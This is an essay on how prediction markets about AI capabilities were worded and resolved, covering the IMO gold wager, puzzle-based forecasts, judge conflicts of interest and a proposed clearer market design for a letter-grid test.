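Early in 2025, traders disagreed about whether OpenAI's new o3-mini could settle the market by solving the 2024 problems. One of them, AdamK, thought it should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen those problems. Eric Neyman, who had bought 10,000 units of NO in play money, answered that the AI had to exist before the contest it was taking. A YES holder worried that one of the forecasters might admit he was wrong by the letter but claim to be right "in spirit". Christiano then said on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. A separate Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, had avoided this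 dispute because its rules excluded earlier contests.

Before the July contest, Christiano also published a long account of how he would decide. He dropped the requirements for Lean and open source. A company could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible. The system could produce many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one itself. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule picked the answer, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that succeeded.

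Christiano also had a rule for missing timings. Suppose a company solved one of a day's problems almost instantly and a second in two hours, but did not report how long it had spent on the third. He would assume that it had split the time equally between the two slow problems, giving each 2.25 hours, so the two-hour solution would count but a three-hour solution would not.

Publishing the rules in advance made them much more credible. Christiano had his reputation at stake on NO, so if he had first published them after the contest, readers would have had to wonder whether he'd chosen them to fit the result.

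### What happened in July

OpenAI's and Google's models both solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on each score, while IMO graders marked Google's. Google had given its model solutions to earlier problems and some general tips.

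The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other or with human scores. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per question, lets them work together, hints at promising approaches, submits only the best answer, and quietly withdraws the team if nobody finds a solution. A team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold this way, even though the students would still have written every solution.

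Christiano's rules already covered much of Tao's list. They limited the time and barred people from adjusting the system after seeing the problems, though Christiano deliberately allowed parallel work and automatic selection. The rules did not address quiet withdrawals. One success would have been enough even if a hundred companies had tried. That is fine for a wager about whether any AI could win gold, but the result doesn't show how often these models would win it.

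The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's original post recorded that the market later resolved YES and that Christiano confirmed the result. Problem 6, the hardest by his definition, remained unsolved, so his other forecast held up.

Other questions about the same contest resolved NO, including Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which was settled on July 29. Its creator relied on an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper described prompts that got gold-level answers from an existing public model. The creator replied that the prompts contained hints, and that people who know the solutions can pass information to the model without quite meaning to. The extreme case is a prompt that gives the solution and asks the model to repeat it.

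The creator also proposed a test in which everyone who had bet YES would get double their lost winnings if someone found a prompting strategy that won gold in 2025, and the identical strategy then won gold or came close in 2026 with the same old models. This is a good way to separate elicitation from leaked answers, because nobody could have written hints for problems that didn't exist yet.

A real-money question on Polymarket had a different fault: its headline did not mention who had to confirm the win. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists about $1 million in trades and a rule that YES required confirmation from the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had already called the Grand Challenge "basically an inactive idea" in a November 2024 discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a chat forum for Lean users.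 In the latest trades listed, YES sold for a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

Even the market that settled cleanly may not have taught people much. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any that AI had solved. On that account, Yudkowsky earned his bit partly because of which problems the 2025 contest happened to include.

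### "Most humans" and any text task

People bet in a Manifold market on whether, at the end of 2024, there would still be any text-based task that most humans could solve and top models couldn't. The terms allowed humans an hour of teaching and models the best available prompt. Unlike the Olympiad, the market didn't come with its own problems and scoring.

One trader asked who counted as "most humans" and suggested educated Americans aged 12 to 50. The creator chose literate people aged 12 to 70 and added this to the description while the market was running. A task also had to be understandable in 15 minutes and couldn't depend on specialised knowledge, programming or human senses.

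The market's creator described on Manifold how a proper test might work. Experts would each train a random sample of people for an hour. The trainees would then have 15 minutes for each of five problems, and anyone who solved three would win $1,000. Each expert would win $10,000 if at least half of their trainees solved three. The creator didn't expect anyone to run this study, so the market relied on examples and on the "spirit" of the question.

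The examples show how little people know about what most humans can do. One trader proposed tic-tac-toe. Another asked ChatGPT for 78.1 × 63.2 and got 4929.92 instead of 4935.92, then bet YES because a human could do the multiplication and check it many times. A third doubted that most people could do it. When someone suggested ten-digit multiplication with unlimited time and attempts for the human, the creator said the model should then have unlimited attempts too.

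The resolution rules also didn't cover every case. YES required a task that most people could solve but no model could, while NO required a single model that could solve every task most people could. Suppose one model could multiply but not play tic-tac-toe, and another could play but not multiply. These tasks wouldn't support YES, because some model could do each of them, and neither model would support NO, because each would fail one task.

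Both outcomes were also nearly impossible to prove. YES required showing that no prompt would work, and NO required showing that one model could do every suitable task, including tasks nobody had thought of. In practice, persistent failure on one simple task would probably have persuaded most people, which favoured YES. The last recorded price was 95%, but there seems to be no record of a final ruling. The creator's follow-up, Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, runs to the end of 2026 and has traded at 64%.

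### Letter grids and an hour of tinkering

A discussion on the forum LessWrong produced a narrower version of the same forecast. In *2023 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor had suggested that models might still fail a puzzle of her own in July 2025. The puzzle asked for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row.

Christiano got GPT-4 to solve it, but only after telling it that it had used letters instead of words and then that its answer was too short. He also tried harder puzzles, including a 4×4 grid of letters. One row and one column must each repeat a single letter four times, a second column must contain one letter three times, and every other row and column must have four different letters. Here is a solution:

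```
A A A A
A B C D
A B D E
A B E C
```

GPT-4 failed this task. Christiano gave a 70% chance that an AI agent would solve it by the end of 2024. He also "wildly" guessed a 50% chance that by then Taylor couldn't find a similar task that was easy for people but hard for the best public agent, even with an hour of tinkering. He counted a task as easy if at least 5% of college graduates could do it in five minutes, a much lower bar than "most humans".

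This forecast is stricter than it sounds because the person trying to defeat the model has an hour to find a puzzle it fails. If Taylor could test 20 puzzles in that time, a model that solved each with 90% probability would fail at least one of them 88% of the time. To have an even chance of solving all 20, it would need to solve each with nearly 97% probability. A fair version of this rule would count a failure only if the model also failed several new puzzles of the same kind.

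Taylor made the other forecast easier to check by keeping seven puzzles off the internet. She predicted that the best model would probably solve fewer than four of eight puzzles: those seven and one she had posted. She and Christiano agreed that a model failed if it needed someone to point out its mistakes.

Taylor later gave OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, eight puzzles about arranging coloured stones, and it solved seven. She acknowledged that Christiano had expected this and she hadn't. o1 also solved the 20-word puzzle. Christiano's letter grid wasn't among the eight, but he had said in advance that she could replace it with held-out puzzles of similar difficulty. The 50% forecast remains unsettled because nobody seems to have spent the hour tinkering.

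Even in this friendly test, scoring depended partly on how Taylor interpreted the rules. In one puzzle, the colours had to "alternate" around the edge of a grid. o1's first answer repeated a sequence of six colours. Taylor had meant something else, explained the word more precisely, and counted the puzzle as failed when the next answer was wrong. In another puzzle, black and white stones could not be next to coloured ones. o1 used no black or white stones, and Taylor accepted the answer because it obeyed every rule.

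### Ninety percent, two ways

The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* had a fixed prompt, 20 trials and a numerical threshold, but one sentence still left the result open. It was about the Numbers Game, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 30 or more wins. A player who leaves the total between 20 and 29 lets the opponent win at once. The market's creator called this an unforced mistake if the player had another choice.

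The market would resolve YES if GPT-5 "does not make unforced mistakes" of this kind "in 90% or more" of the games. A trader asked whether that meant mistake-free play in at least 90% of the games or only in more than 10%. With 20 games, the first reading requires at least 18 mistake-free games and the second at least three.

Eighteen is the more sensible reading, although it is much stricter than "a tiny bit" of strategy in the title suggests. The creator planned to choose numbers at random when playing against GPT-5. If GPT-5 also chose at random, it would play about 28% of its games without an unforced mistake, so it would get at least three clean games about 95% of the time. A threshold of three therefore can't show whether GPT-5 used strategy. The market stood at 66% in the surviving record, which doesn't include an answer to the trader or a result.

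The criteria for the Lonpos market, on fitting pieces into a pyramid, became harder to meet after betting had begun. Manifold's *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025?* (2025) originally required a public prompt that made a model output "a correct solution". A trader who had bought 1,000 units of NO asked whether the model could search the web. The creator allowed this, but added that the model should be able to produce more than ten solutions on request, so that it couldn't just copy one.

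The concern was reasonable, and the creator had warned that the rules might change in the first three days. But a model that gets each solution right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of getting ten in a row. The clarification therefore helped the trader who had asked for it and hurt anyone who had already bought YES. A puzzle with a different starting position would have addressed copying while still requiring only one solution. The market was at 5% after the change.

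### Who decides

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it and may also bet on it, which the site encourages. Creators have pointed out that the site could easily forbid the practice. Critics answer that in a real-money market, someone who judged a question while holding a stake in it would almost certainly be breaking the law.

The creator of the text-task market had bet on NO. There is no sign that this bet affected any decision, but it made one trader, who thought that models couldn't play tic-tac-toe, reluctant to bet. A conflict of interest can therefore distort a market's price before the judge has ruled, by keeping away people who disagree with the judge.

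Naming outside judges helps only if they have nothing to gain. The Olympiad market named the two forecasters as judges and let "either" acknowledge success, so Yudkowsky could have settled it by declaring that he had won. Christiano recognised this and wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory over a late-2025 attempt, the market would probably resolve YES even though the two of them hadn't been predicting the same event. When traders on Manifold asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule, he said only that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had been settled. Requiring the loser to concede would have been safer, and the loser did more or less concede.

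Manifold's staff and the moderators they appoint can overturn a ruling, but usually do so only in extreme cases. They can also void a market and return the bets, as happened with a sweepstakes version of the Olympiad question that offered cash prizes. Voiding is right when the test can't take place, for instance because the company has withdrawn the model. Allowing it more generally is dangerous, since a judge who is about to lose could use it to get the stake back. Traders in the market on GPT-4 and the ARC puzzles also asked for a void when they disagreed about hybrid systems, and people who ask at that stage usually know which side they have bet on.

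### The letter and the intent

The Olympiad results set off the same argument among Lean users. Google's model was private and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so it met neither the challenge's open-source requirement nor its Lean requirement. In Lean Zulip's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), the user Ad Astra suggested relaxing both, on the view that the challenge was meant to produce results others could verify and the IMO's graders had verified these.

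Another user, Kunvar Thaman, replied that nobody can waive agreed criteria afterwards. Traders bet on the criteria as written. If a judge can rule by the criteria's purpose instead, traders have to predict the judge as well as the AI, and a biased judge has much more room to choose the convenient answer.

The purpose of a wager's conditions is also easy to misread. Ad Astra had taken the requirements for Lean-style provers and open source as a means of verification. Buzzard joined the discussion and wrote that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand both, because he wanted to promote them.

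The best argument for following intent is that people often copy conditions they don't care about. Yudkowsky didn't care whether a company published its code, and a NO for that reason would have given him no information about AI's mathematical ability. Strict reading also rewards whoever finds a loophole. In the Numbers Game, the literal wording supports two answers, so a judge has to look beyond it.

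It seems best to settle a wager by its wording where that has one clear meaning, and by its stated purpose only where it doesn't. When an interpretation is made matters at least as much. Christiano departed far from the Grand Challenge's text, but he did so publicly before the contest, while traders could still change their bets.

### A vague question rewritten

The text-task market is the vaguest of these. A clearer version for early 2027 could test one model on one task. Before anyone bets, it would also establish how well people can do that task.

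| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will GPT-6.2 Astra solve 44 or fewer of 50 new 4×4 letter-grid puzzles, a task that most adults can learn in an hour? |
| Human standard | Trading opens only after a published trial with 100 randomly chosen literate adults. Each gets an hour of teaching, then ten puzzles with five minutes for each. At least 60 people must solve nine or more. |
| Model and version | The exact version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI's API lists on the day trading opens, at its highest reasoning effort. |
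| Access date | The judge runs the test through the public API between February 1 and 7, 2027. |
| Allowed help | One fixed prompt of up to 1,000 words. Anyone may submit one by January 29. The judge tries each on the same 20 practice puzzles and uses the best, or the earliest if there is a tie. No code, web access, other models or human replies. |
| Problem source | A program, public from the first day of trading, makes the puzzles and confirms that each has a solution. The first national lottery draw after January 29 supplies its random seed. The question names the lottery. |
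| Trials | One reply for each of the 50 puzzles. The judge repeats a call that fails for technical reasons up to five times. A reply that reaches the output limit counts as wrong. |
| Threshold | YES at 44 or fewer correct grids, NO at 45 or more. Any grid that meets all the written conditions is correct. |
| Judge | A named person with a named deputy. Neither may bet or work for an AI company, and their fee doesn't depend on the result. |
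| Evidence | By February 14, the judge publishes the prompt, the seed, every reply, the failed calls and the checking program's output. |
| Ambiguity | Clear wording stands. If it has two meanings, the judge chooses the one that better tests whether the model can do this task by written reasoning, and announces the choice before the run. If a doubt appears only afterwards and would change the result, the question is void. |
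| Other void cases | OpenAI withdraws that version before the test, or a puzzle still has no reply after five repeats. |

The human trial requires 60 of 100 people to reach the standard because a bare majority could easily be luck. If only half of all adults could reach it, 60 or more would do so in about 3% of such trials. The puzzles come after the prompts, so nobody can write hints for them or choose the ones the model happens to fail.

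Most of the cost comes from teaching 100 people for an hour each, which is presumably why nobody did it for the original market. The new question is also narrower than the original. A YES would be good evidence that there is a simple text task that most people can learn but this model can't do reliably. A NO would rule out only letter grids, so anyone who still believed such a task existed would have to name another one and pay for another trial.
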